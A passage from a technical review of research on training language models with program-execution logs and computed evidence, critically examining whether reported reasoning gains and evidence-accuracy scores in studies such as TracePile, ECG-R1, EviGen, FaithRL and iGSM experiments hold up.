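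Translated logs helped most with coding, where the 8B model gained 12.4 points but the 4B model gained only 1.3. Mathematics scores barely changed. Gains on the other tasks were 2.5 and 2.8 points, and CodeI/O explanations produced much of the 2.8-point gain without any logs.

Some of these gains may come from shorter reasoning, which is a benefit but a different one from more accurate reasoning. Before training, 116 of the 8B model's responses on LiveBench hit the length limit, and after training on translated logs only 54 did. A response that hits the limit often has no final answer, so a model can score higher just by producing shorter responses.

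TracePile's main experiment took four base models and fine-tuned each one on a general instruction dataset, with or without TracePile as a first stage. These are the average gains in percentage points from adding TracePile:

| Base model | Code | Algorithms | Mathematics | Logic and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | +6.8 | +3.8 | +6.4 | +3.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +10.1 | +9.9 | +2.4 | +1.3 |
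| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.3 | +5.1 | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +3.2 | +6.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

(The paper also reports much larger gains for models that skipped instruction tuning, such as a rise from 4.5% to 46.0% on one set of graph problems. Some of those base models followed instructions poorly, so learning how to respond to a question probably accounts for part of the increase.)

The largest mathematics gain was 6.4 points, for LLaMA-3-8B. Nearly half of it comes from one of 11 benchmarks, a set of SAT questions on which the score rose from 40.6% to 75.0%. The SAT scores move in steps of about three points, so the set probably has only 32 questions, and the overall gain is less reliable than its size suggests.

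TracePile contains 1.17 million explanations of programs that solve mathematical problems, so better mathematics scores may come from practice on mathematics rather than transfer. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 60.0% on mathematics without TracePile and 62.4% with all of it. In an ablation (a rerun with one component removed), Chen and colleagues left out the mathematical part of TracePile, and the model averaged 60.6%. The 1.4 million explanations of other programs therefore raised the mathematics average by 0.6 points.

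The clearest sign of transfer beyond code comes from Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task in which people swap items several times and the model must work out who ends up with what. A Qwen2.5 model's score rose from 68.4% to 87.6% with TracePile training. The task contains no code, but it closely resembles following a program because the model has to keep a list of values up to date, which the TracePile explanations train it to do.

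Thakur and colleagues report gains over the base models of up to 30 points in predicting outputs and up to 28 in predicting inputs. Their other tests, writing and explaining programs, also involve code, so these results do not show whether the skill transfers to mathematics or logic.

### Larger experiments and new limits in 2026

A much larger experiment at Meta found a similar pattern. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) logged runs of about 30 million Python functions and used Qwen3-32B to translate the logs into explanations. The model also had to give the function's output, and the pipeline discarded the explanation if that output was wrong, which left about 80 million explanations.

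The check does not cover the steps, so an explanation with a wrong step can still pass, as one of the published samples shows. In that sample, a program works through the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and stores a running value, which is 1 at every position. The explanation gives the right output but includes the false statement that the value was "incrementally adding 1" at each step.

Maimon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with and without these explanations, keeping the amount of training equal. They tested input and output prediction on *CRUXEval*, a benchmark by Gu, Rozière and colleagues with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines.

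| Test | 3B without | 3B with | 7B without | 7B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs (CRUXEval) | 37.5 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 75.5 |
| Predicting inputs (CRUXEval) | 36.1 | 44.5 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 19.5 | 20.3 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.8 | 72.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 39.8 | 40.6 | 51.8 | 52.8 |

The models became far better at the task they were trained on and somewhat better at its reverse, but their ability to write programs and do mathematics hardly changed. This is strong evidence that training on program execution does not automatically bring large gains outside execution, at least for models of this size, because the dataset was thousands of times larger than Jung and colleagues' and the comparison held the training budget fixed.

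Predicting a program's output can still be useful if a model does it deliberately. Maimon and colleagues trained a larger Meta model, CWM, both to solve programming problems and to predict what programs print. It could then write a solution, simulate it on the example tests and repair it if the predicted output was wrong. With up to ten rounds, it solved 63.2% of one set of competition problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems and given a single attempt. Running the programs instead of simulating them gave 65.3%.

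Models still struggle to work backwards through a program. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests whether a model can carry out an algorithm and then invert it to recover the original input. QwQ-32B was the strongest model in the study before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning it on translated execution logs did not overcome its failures. The paper's explanation is that the models cannot maintain and invert a changing state. Thakur and colleagues' gains on predicting inputs do not contradict this, because finding an input that gives the right output for one short function is easier than completing a consistent round trip.

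Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *The Imitation Game*. They suspected that models given a programming problem recall a memorised solution instead of reasoning. In a preliminary test, a Qwen3 model started writing code for 38.7% of problems in their original wording, but for only 0.7% after a language model rewrote them as everyday stories. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 42.2%. Their method, MIMIC, therefore hides each program inside a story. It runs the program with probes that record selected values, and a language model turns those values into a solution to the story problem.

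Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on these solutions and tested them on reading, science, general knowledge and logic. The average score, excluding the researchers' own benchmark, rose by 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.1 for Qwen3-8B and 3.9 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model (a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning). Mathematics scores rose by 0.8, 2.4 and 8.5 points, respectively. So training on reasoning derived from program execution can help outside code when the problems no longer look like code.

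However, much of that benefit may not be specific to execution. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models on ordinary mathematics data. On the same non-code tests, MIMIC beat the mathematics data by 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, but trailed it by 0.5 for the DeepSeek model.

Zhang and colleagues also compared MIMIC with earlier methods, and translated logs appeared to perform poorly. A baseline called ExecGrounded, apparently Jung and colleagues' method, lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the BBH logic and language puzzles from 76.0% to 66.9%, whereas Jung and colleagues had found a rise from 75.5% to 81.4% with the same base model.

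There are reasons not to put much weight on this contradiction. The two groups may have used different evaluation settings, and the comparison seems to have a problem. The scores for two other baselines, one of them TracePile's method, are identical to those for models trained on raw competition problems. Either Zhang and colleagues used those models as stand-ins or they copied the rows by mistake.

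### Holding problems and answers fixed

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of the steps being true. As with BrainCoT, that would take a second training run with the same problems and correct answers, but with false values in otherwise similar traces.

Jung and colleagues' comparison with CodeI/O comes fairly close to isolating the effect of correct steps. Both datasets take problems and programs from the same source and use the same model to write the reasoning. The main difference is whether that model saw the execution log. But the log also improves the answers: Qwen3-32B judged the final output correct in 98.3% of the translated logs and 87.3% of the CodeI/O explanations. A model trained on CodeI/O data therefore learns from more wrong answers as well as more wrong steps, and either could explain its lower scores. Keeping only the problems where both versions reached the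 right answer would have separated the two effects.

The TracePile study compared different kinds of mathematical training data on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Trained on explanations of program runs, the model scored 80.8% on GSM8K and 50.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Trained on the original code solutions, it scored 80.1% and 46.1%. Ordinary written solutions did slightly better than the explanations, at 82.1% and 51.1%. The explanations had a large advantage in predicting program outputs, where the model scored 35.5%, compared with 17.4% for the written solutions.

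Even here, the problems may have differed. The paper's text describes replacing only the mathematical part of TracePile, but its results table lists each alternative as the whole first stage of training. If the table is right, the alternatives also lacked TracePile's competition and algorithm problems, which could explain the gap in predicting outputs.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same problems and answers. They rewarded one version only for a correct final answer, and the other based on how many of the program's recorded intermediate values its reasoning got right. Checking the intermediate values raised the average score by 1.4 points on general reasoning and 1.1 on mathematics, but lowered it by 0.5 on code. Most of the general reasoning gain came from GPQA, a benchmark of science questions. Most of the mathematics gain came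 from AIME, a short competition exam on which the score rose from 26.7% to 30.0%.

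## Whether the evidence a trained model cites is true

Evidence accuracy is easiest to compute for traces in BrainCoT's style, because a program can recompute every level they state. If a trace states $K$ items, its evidence accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat{\ell}_k=\ell_k],$$

where $\hat{\ell}_k$ is the level the model stated for item $k$ and $\ell_k$ is the recomputed level. The bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

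A hypothetical trace might describe delta power as "high", spectral entropy as "low", zero-crossing rate as "low" and line length as "relatively high". If the program rates line length as only "moderate" but gives the other three features the same ratings as the trace, three of the four items match and the evidence accuracy is 75%.

Random guessing among the five levels gets 20% of items right on average, and gets at least three out of four right in only about 3% of traces. An average of 75% over many traces would therefore be far above chance, but a model could also beat chance by reciting the levels typical of a class.

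The share of traces with every item correct is a stricter measure. If 75% of items are correct and errors are independent, that share would be only about 32%.

The BrainCoT paper reports neither number, so the best evidence on this question comes from heart recordings and from text.

### True statements chosen to fit an answer

Evidence accuracy covers only the evidence a model cites. For example, a model might read all 48 of BrainCoT's features perfectly in a recording where 24 are typical of deep sleep and 24 of REM sleep. If it classified the recording as deep sleep for some unrelated reason and then cited four features that fit, its evidence accuracy would be 100%. It would also score 100% if it chose REM sleep and cited four features typical of that stage.

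There are 10,626 ways to choose four features from 24, so the model can write many entirely true traces for either answer. Even if only eight of the 48 features favoured the wrong answer, it could write 70 different true traces for that answer.

BrainCoT's training traces don't encourage a model to cherry-pick evidence, because the program draws features without using the label. Later training could encourage cherry-picking, for instance if a grader preferred explanations in which all the evidence agreed. Measuring evidence accuracy would not reveal this change.

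One remedy is to decide in advance which measurements the model must report, whatever it concludes. Doctors read ECGs this way, working through rate, rhythm, intervals and so on in a set order.

### ECG-R1: measured intervals and textbook thresholds

In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to follow such a checklist. To make the training data, they used a fixed program called FeatureDB to measure every heartbeat in each of an ECG's 12 leads (different electrical views of the heart). The program produced 14 series of values per lead, including PR intervals, QRS durations and wave heights.

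Jin and colleagues also arranged a reading procedure from a cardiology textbook into five phases: rate and rhythm; electrical conduction; enlarged chambers; poor blood supply and heart attacks; and salt imbalances and the QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). They gave the measurements and the textbook's thresholds to a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which wrote an interpretation that went through the phases, combined the findings and ended in a diagnosis. The model also had to rule out conditions that resemble the diagnosis, which makes it harder to select only the evidence that supports it.

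The result was 30,000 interpretations. As with Jung and colleagues' translated execution logs, a language model wrote the sentences using numbers from a program. The method does not compare the finished sentences with the numbers.

ECG-R1 is built on an 8-billion-parameter model and receives the recording as a signal, an image or both. It does not receive FeatureDB's measurements, so it has to estimate any interval it cites. Its training data also include ECGInstruct, a public dataset. Oh and colleagues say a Llama model wrote that dataset without access to the signals.

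After supervised fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on 3,948 of the examples. For each one, DeepSeek picked up to three short evidence phrases from each of the six steps of the reference interpretation. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{\text{reference phrases that appear in step } k}{\text{reference phrases for step } k}.$$

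$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains a reasoning trace. $R_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the number of diagnoses that the response and the correct answer share, divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both.

In an invented example, the phrases for the conduction step are "prolonged PR interval", "normal QRS duration" and "left axis deviation". A response that contains two of them gets two thirds of the credit for that step. "The PR interval is prolonged" gets no credit for the first phrase because the words have to match. The reward doesn't penalize false statements, so a response with all three phrases and an invented abnormality still gets full evidence credit. The reward therefore encourages the model to reproduce evidence from the reference text. It never checks statements against the signal, although the reference text starts from real measurements.

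### What the evidence scores measured

Jin and colleagues tested ECG-R1 on 2,381 recordings. Two language models, first DeepSeek and then GLM-5, graded the outputs. The table compares ECG-R1 with GEM, an earlier ECG model. A language model wrote GEM's training explanations from diagnoses and measured features, but without the textbook procedure. The first three measures run from 0 to 100. "Lead evidence" is the total points for correct, relevant statements about particular leads.

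| Measure | Grader | GEM | ECG-R1, fine-tuned | ECG-R1, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | DeepSeek | 74.7 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| Diagnosis accuracy | GLM-5 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Feature grounding | DeepSeek | 65.3 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| Feature grounding | GLM-5 | 74.2 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | DeepSeek | 63.2 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | GLM-5 | 69.2 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
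| Lead evidence | DeepSeek | 4.41 | 5.53 | 5.81 |
| Lead evidence | GLM-5 | 4.87 | 4.53 | 4.66 |

ECG-R1 is clearly the better diagnostician, and general-purpose models were far behind (GPT-5.1 Instant scored 31.5 for diagnosis with DeepSeek as the grader).

The evidence scores are harder to interpret because DeepSeek wrote the training interpretations, chose the phrases for the reward and graded the results, so it may favour text that resembles its own. When GLM-5 grades the results instead, ECG-R1 keeps most of its advantage over GEM, but GEM scores higher on lead evidence, and reinforcement learning brings almost no benefit.

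Under the grading instructions, an interpretation scores 100 for feature grounding if it cites ECG findings comprehensively and links them to diagnoses, and 0 if it "lacks specific waveform references". An interpretation that cites a specific but false PR interval could therefore score well, so a score of 80.6 does not mean that 80.6% of the cited evidence is true.

Four cardiologists provided a more direct check by rating 100 cases for medical errors on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "mostly accurate" and 5 "completely accurate". ECG-R1 averaged 4.34, a real improvement on GEM's 3.89, although a single rating for a whole interpretation doesn't show how many of its statements were wrong.

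In one of two ablations, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on either GEM's explanations or their own, using the same recordings and no reinforcement learning. Diagnosis accuracy was 74.3 with GEM's explanations and 79.3 with their own, and feature grounding was 66.2 and 79.9. Both sets of explanations drew on measured features, so the gain comes from the textbook procedure and how it organises the text rather than from measurement itself. The largest gain, 20.5 points, was on a measure that rewards a "structured clinical approach", a phrase that comes close to describing the training format.

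The other ablation removed the evidence term from the reward. Diagnosis accuracy hardly changed (80.0 without it and 80.3 with it), but feature grounding was 78.5 instead of 80.6, and lead evidence was 4.72 instead of 5.81. Without the term, both of these evidence scores were lower than before reinforcement learning. Responses also got shorter during training, since leaving out evidence did not reduce the reward. The evidence term may mainly help by stopping the model from dropping its evidence.

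### Asking for the evidence one step at a time

Graders given only text can't check whether a finding is in the ECG recording, so Oh and colleagues built the ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark. It has more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses, and the answers come from their measuring pipeline.

Each case in the benchmark begins with a diagnostic question, such as whether the ECG suggests a particular heart block. Further questions cover every finding the diagnosis requires. The model has to pick the relevant criterion, determine whether the finding is present, and locate it by choosing the leads, the stretch of the recording or the range that contains the measured value. Finally, it decides whether the findings so far settle the diagnosis. A case has about 11 questions on average.

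ECG-R1 answered 85.9% of the opening questions correctly on PTB-XL, one of the benchmark's two source datasets, but completed the entire chain without a mistake in only 6.4% of cases. GEM scored 84.4% and 4.4% on the same two measures. OpenTSLM, which was trained on GPT-4o's rationales, scored 54.2% and 0.7%, compared with 49.7% and 0.2% for random answers.

Completing a chain is a harsh standard, because one wrong answer in 11 questions fails it. Oh and colleagues therefore had two physicians take the same test on 73 of the PTB-XL cases. The physicians completed 56% and 71% of the chains, while ECG-R1 completed 8% on the same cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by type of question.

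| Question | Random guessing | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion matters? | – | 60.4 | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100, 100 |
| Is the finding present? | 50 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6, 93.4 |
| Which leads show it? | – | 48.8 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6, 100 |
| Where in the recording is it? | 25 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100, 99.4 |
| Which range is the measurement in? | 20 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3, 100 |
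| Is the diagnosis settled? | 33 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8, 92.3 |

The measurement question is the closest published equivalent of the evidence-accuracy formula, since the model picks one of five ranges and its choice is checked against a computed value. After training on 30,000 interpretations built from measured intervals, ECG-R1 got 29.9% right. On cases from the other source dataset, MIMIC-IV-ECG, it got 24.1%. The percentages imply only about 108 measurement questions there, too few to distinguish that result from the 20% expected from guessing.

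The ranges are narrow (10 milliseconds for QRS duration), but the physicians could tell them apart. ECG-R1 was noticeably better at detecting whether a finding was present. It seems to have learned to recognise long intervals but not to measure them.

The training loss may be partly responsible. If the target text contains 214 milliseconds, next-token training does not inherently penalize an answer of 290 more than one of 210. Jin and colleagues report a related weakness in ECG-R1, which has trouble estimating QT intervals because its training text covers those numbers unevenly. They suggest adding a training objective that scores numerical error directly.

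The test conditions may partly explain ECG-R1's poor results. It was trained to write complete interpretations, but the benchmark uses a long multiple-choice dialogue. When Oh and colleagues gave it all the correct findings for the final decision, it chose the right diagnosis only 22.6% of the time, because it kept answering that it needed further findings. When "yes" and "no" were the only options, its accuracy was about 90%. Oh and colleagues also gave it the ECG only as an image, without the signal input it can normally use.

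But the answer format doesn't seem to fully explain the low completion rate. When the model had to write the time or measured value, it completed 5.8% of the PTB-XL chains, slightly fewer than when it chose from options. In a version of the test that didn't penalize wrong "further findings" decisions, completion rose only to 6.7%.

Oh and colleagues also ran the test without any ECG. ECG-R1's accuracy on the opening question fell from 85.9% to 50.1%, so it does use the recording for its diagnoses. But the average number of steps it passed per finding, out of four, fell by only about 0.3, from 1.79 to 1.51. Part of the 1.51 reflects textbook knowledge, because choosing the right criterion doesn't require a recording. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models form an overall impression of the ECG and make little use of its details.

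A fairer test of ECG-R1 would compare the intervals in its own interpretations with FeatureDB's measurements of the same recordings. Neither paper reports that comparison. Until someone makes it, the benchmark gives good reason to doubt the numbers ECG-R1 cites, even when its diagnosis is right.

### Quotations that a program can look up

Evidence is easier to check when the input is text, because a model can quote the text and a program can search for the quotation. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) uses such quotations to explain predictions from patients' health records, which average about 100,000 tokens in two of its three datasets. The tasks are to predict death within a year of leaving hospital and, for young children, later diagnoses of autism or ADHD.

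EviGen first trains a small model to find the passages that best predict the outcome and score how much each contributed to the prediction. A general language model then receives the top passages and writes an explanation with five factors. Each factor includes an exact quotation, a reference to the source note and a sentence or two of reasoning. In one published example, the quotation is about ADHD in a child's father, brother and sister, and the reasoning is that this family history raises the child's risk.

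Li and colleagues split the question of whether an explanation is supported into two checks:

1. **Does the quotation exist?** A program confirms that the cited note is in the patient's record and that the quoted words appear in it.
2. **Does the reasoning follow?** GPT-4o reads the explanation without the record. It judges whether each piece of reasoning follows from its quotation and adds no new facts, and then does the same for the overall summary.

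The two checks involve 22 separate tests, and an explanation has to pass all of them. These are the pass rates on the mortality task, in percent:

| Writer and input | Quotations exist | Reasoning follows, if quotations exist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, whole record | 9.0 | 67.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EviGen | 72.6 | 81.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole record | 28.5 | 94.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, EviGen | 55.7 | 94.2 | 52.5 |
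| GPT-4o-mini, whole record | 24.9 | 92.6 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, EviGen | 72.9 | 88.6 | 64.6 |

A model that passed each of the 22 tests 97.6% of the time would have an overall pass rate of only 58.8%, assuming the tests were independent. Quotations and reasoning need separate checks because a judge looking only at the reasoning can miss wrong quotations. When Qwen3-32B was given whole records on the ADHD task, only 3.3% of its explanations had all their quotations right, yet the reasoning in those explanations passed every time.

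EviGen's language models had no extra training in how to cite evidence. The improvement comes from giving them a short list of passages and a format that ties each claim to one of them. When the two were varied separately, the format raised the joint pass rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, and the better choice of passages added another 3 to 12. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to cite text accurately should therefore compare it with one that has this kind of help but not the fine-tuning. With GPT-4o-mini on the ADHD task, however, a standard search for relevant passages gave a higher joint pass rate than EviGen (68.7% against 60.8%).

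A quotation can also appear in the record and still mislead. A later note may correct it, for example, and the judge can't detect this because it isn't given the record. The selection of passages can mislead too. EviGen picks them before the language model starts writing, so the model can't search the record for support. But it picks the passages that contributed most to the prediction, and five accurate quotations may leave out important evidence against that prediction.

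Seven medical students rated EviGen's explanations slightly higher than standard ones (3.49 versus 3.34 out of 5). They could not see the records and had to assume that the quotations were real, so their ratings measure usefulness rather than truth.

### Rewarding supported steps

Reinforcement learning can build a check of this kind into training. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, worked with questions that require facts from several documents. In some cases a necessary document was missing, and the right response was "I don't know". The datasets list the evidence that each question requires, so a verifier can check whether each reasoning step uses only that evidence. (The paper calls such steps "faithful", but the check concerns support in the documents and not how the model arrived at its answer.)

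Rewarding only the answer also reinforces any unsupported steps that came before it. To prevent this, FaithRL compares several responses to the same question and multiplies the update for each step by

$$M = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the response scored above average} \\ 1-V & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V$ is 1 for a supported step and 0 for an unsupported one. If a response has two supported steps, one unsupported step and a correct answer, training reinforces only the two supported steps. If its answer is wrong and it scores below average, training discourages only the unsupported step. (The full formula can let through a fraction of the other updates, but the results were best with none.)

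The verifier accepts only evidence that the question needs, so it counts a true but irrelevant statement as unsupported. This rules out one form of selective citation, padding an answer with true facts, but only because someone has already marked which evidence each question needs.

FaithRL also changes the reward for the final answer. If the original model answers correctly at a rate $x_0$ and wrongly at a rate $y_0$, the reward is $y_0$ for a correct answer, 0 for an unnecessary "I don't know" and $-x_0$ for a wrong answer. On an answerable question, guessing then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. With the original Llama-3.1-8B's average rates of 62.3% correct and 30.4% wrong, the threshold would be about 67%.

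The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% as a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with FaithRL. The share did not improve meaningfully with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only correct answers. The 82.5% is somewhat generous because it was measured on the training questions and FaithRL rewards supported steps directly.

Gains on test questions were smaller. Across three datasets, the Qwen model gave wrong answers 7.3% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% under GRPO, with about the same share of correct responses (82.4% and 82.8%). Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the reward for the final answer, which in an ablation cut them to 8.8% on its own but also lowered correct responses to 79.8%. Adding the step-level check restored the lost accuracy and reduced wrong answers slightly further.

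Gui and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics problems, using a language model to compare each sentence with a reference solution. On GSM8K, accuracy was 14.6 points higher than with GRPO, and the share of supported steps in correctly answered problems rose from 52.3% to 68.3%. This is better evidence that the models learned to make supported statements, since the mathematics problems were not used in training. ECG-R1's evidence reward gave no comparable assurance that the model's statements were supported, because it never penalised unsupported ones.

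### Low hallucination scores without citations

A reported drop in hallucinations (unsupported or invented statements) can mean less than it seems to. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six small models to answer questions in English and Hindi from numbered passages and to cite the passage that supported each claim. The models were trained first on translation, then on English dialogues with citations, then on dialogues in both languages.

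The share of LLaMA-3.2-1B's responses with hallucinations rose to 66.5% after the translation stage and fell to 0.9% after the English dialogues. In English it fell to zero, but the English responses no longer contained any citations, so the model's citation score was also zero. The model later learned to cite in Hindi, where 94.2% of its responses included a citation, but not in English.

Pandya concludes that avoiding hallucinations and learning to cite are separate skills, but the scoring could also explain the paper's results. The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of responses with unsupported claims. In its reinforcement-learning stage, however, the "hallucination penalty" applies when a response cites a passage number that doesn't exist. If the reported rate is calculated the same way, a model that never cites anything has a hallucination rate of zero.

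The other scores fit this explanation. LLaMA-3.2-1B scored only 0.288 out of 1 in English on an automatic measure of whether responses agree with the passages, at the same stage where its hallucination rate was zero. Flan-T5-Base, a smaller model, had no recorded hallucinations and a near-perfect citation score of 0.980, but its agreement score was 0.121. The agreement measure may be too strict for conversational text, but scores this low would still be unlikely if every claim had support.

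A high citation score also seems easy to achieve. Flan-T5-Base scored 0.960 in English before any of this training, when its responses were little like the reference answers. As Pandya points out, a model can cite the right passage number without having used the passage.

### Fine-tuning that taught a model to invent figures

Fine-tuning can also make cited evidence much worse. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of financial writing. They trained another on about 3,500 examples, which combined the same kind of writing with financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both trained versions then summarised 240 financial texts, and a program flagged any summary containing an amount of money that it could not find in the source.

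The program flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those it wrote after training on financial writing, and 90.8% after the calculation exercises were added. (The last figure comes from the results; the abstract gives 98%.) The original model's true rate was probably lower, because many of its flagged summaries had copied an amount correctly but the program failed to match it.

Half of the source texts contained no absolute amounts, so a correct summary of them would include none. The original model added an amount in 0.8% of these cases, while the fine-tuned models added one in 96.7% and 90.0%. The fine-tuned models were largely repeating stock phrases. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of all summaries from the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the model that also did calculations.

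Li and Liu tested whether the extra calculation training did harm only because it increased the amount of training. They trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and the program flagged 64.6% of its summaries. More training alone therefore did not raise the rate, although this model often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less room for invented amounts.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the problem either. Training on calculation exercises alone raised the share of test calculations within 1% of the right answer from zero to 32%, but the models became worse at recognising when they had no numbers to report.

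Training on computed evidence may teach a model to make up measurements, even when every statement in the training text is true. BrainCoT's templates always state four levels, so the model never sees an example that leaves one out because the recording is too noisy to measure. A model trained this way is likely to state all four levels whether or not it can read the signal. Training examples that say a measurement is unavailable when the program can't compute it reliably would at least give the model an alternative to making one up.

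## Whether valid training traces produce valid reasoning

A model can read every value correctly and still combine the values wrongly. To test for this, researchers need problems where a program can check whether each step uses the right facts and states them correctly, such as synthetic arithmetic and mazes. Most of the experiments come from a group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, who argue that people should stop treating traces as reasoning.

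### Arithmetic with known dependencies

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that Ye and colleagues built to study how language models reason. Here is one of its problems, slightly reworded. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

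All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference solution has five steps:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, which leaves 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

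The walruses are irrelevant. The problem gives no formula for the last two quantities, so the model has to supply the rule that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its glands.

A program reads the model's trace and makes four checks:

1. Each step uses only names that the trace has already defined.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that it depends on.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

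Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic check. Computing a manatee's number of organs as A + w fails the dependency check because A is the number of manatees, not glands. This step fails even though A and Q are both 21.

The checks are slightly lenient because they ignore how a step combines its inputs. In one published trace, the last step should have multiplied the number of each animal by the number of bones it has. The model used the right six quantities but swapped the bone counts for crocodiles and lizards. The trace passed, although the answer was wrong.

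### Valid traces in, some invalid traces out

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations (the manatee problem takes five). Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
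| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

Accuracy rounds to 100.0% across the training range of one to 15 operations, so training on valid traces almost always produced valid reasoning on problems of familiar length. On problems about 50% longer than any in training, nearly a third of the correct answers came with a faulty derivation.

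The 31.6% figure is less bad than it sounds, because one bad step makes a whole trace invalid. The kinds of error are more worrying. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and none of those traces failed because of arithmetic. In 352 cases the program could not parse the trace, for example because it contained a symbol that the model had never defined. Another 384 traces had errors that someone reading only the trace would miss. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

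The wrong quantity usually did not change the final answer. In 234 of 377 such traces, the wrong step happened to give the right value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM because it has only 23 possible values and any product that includes a zero is zero. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these mistakes would probably have led to wrong answers, which would have lowered the share of correct answers with invalid traces without improving the model's reasoning.

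Answers that follow valid traces are still more likely to be right. On problems with 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces ended in the right answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. Checking traces mechanically would therefore help someone decide which answers to trust. A right answer becomes much weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer.

These results also seem fairly stable. Accuracy at 23 operations differed by about ten points between two runs, but the share of correct answers with valid traces was 68% in both. Training for twice as long raised it only to 71%. (Ye and colleagues had reported much better results with the same recipe. In their tests, 76.8% of the hardest problems had a right answer and a valid trace, compared with 39.7% here.)

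Ye and colleagues also took the absence of unnecessary steps in the models' traces as a sign that the models plan which quantities they need. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces had no unnecessary steps either. When they trained a model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem, 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% when the training traces had no such steps.

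Every training question also asked about the last quantity in the chain, so a model that always computed to the end would look as if it were planning. Puduppully and colleagues therefore asked the original model about other quantities in the same problems. The share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. This looks like a weak habit from training. Over 90% of the correct solutions still left out everything unnecessary, which a model that always computed to the end could not do.

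### Scrambled traces and traces from other problems

If a model benefits from traces because they are valid derivations, damaging the training traces should remove the benefit. Puduppully and colleagues tested this in two ways, keeping the final answers in the training data correct. For one set of models, they replaced the first part of every training trace with a block of the same tokens in random order. For another, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15% on the harder problems.

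| Training trace | 1–15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
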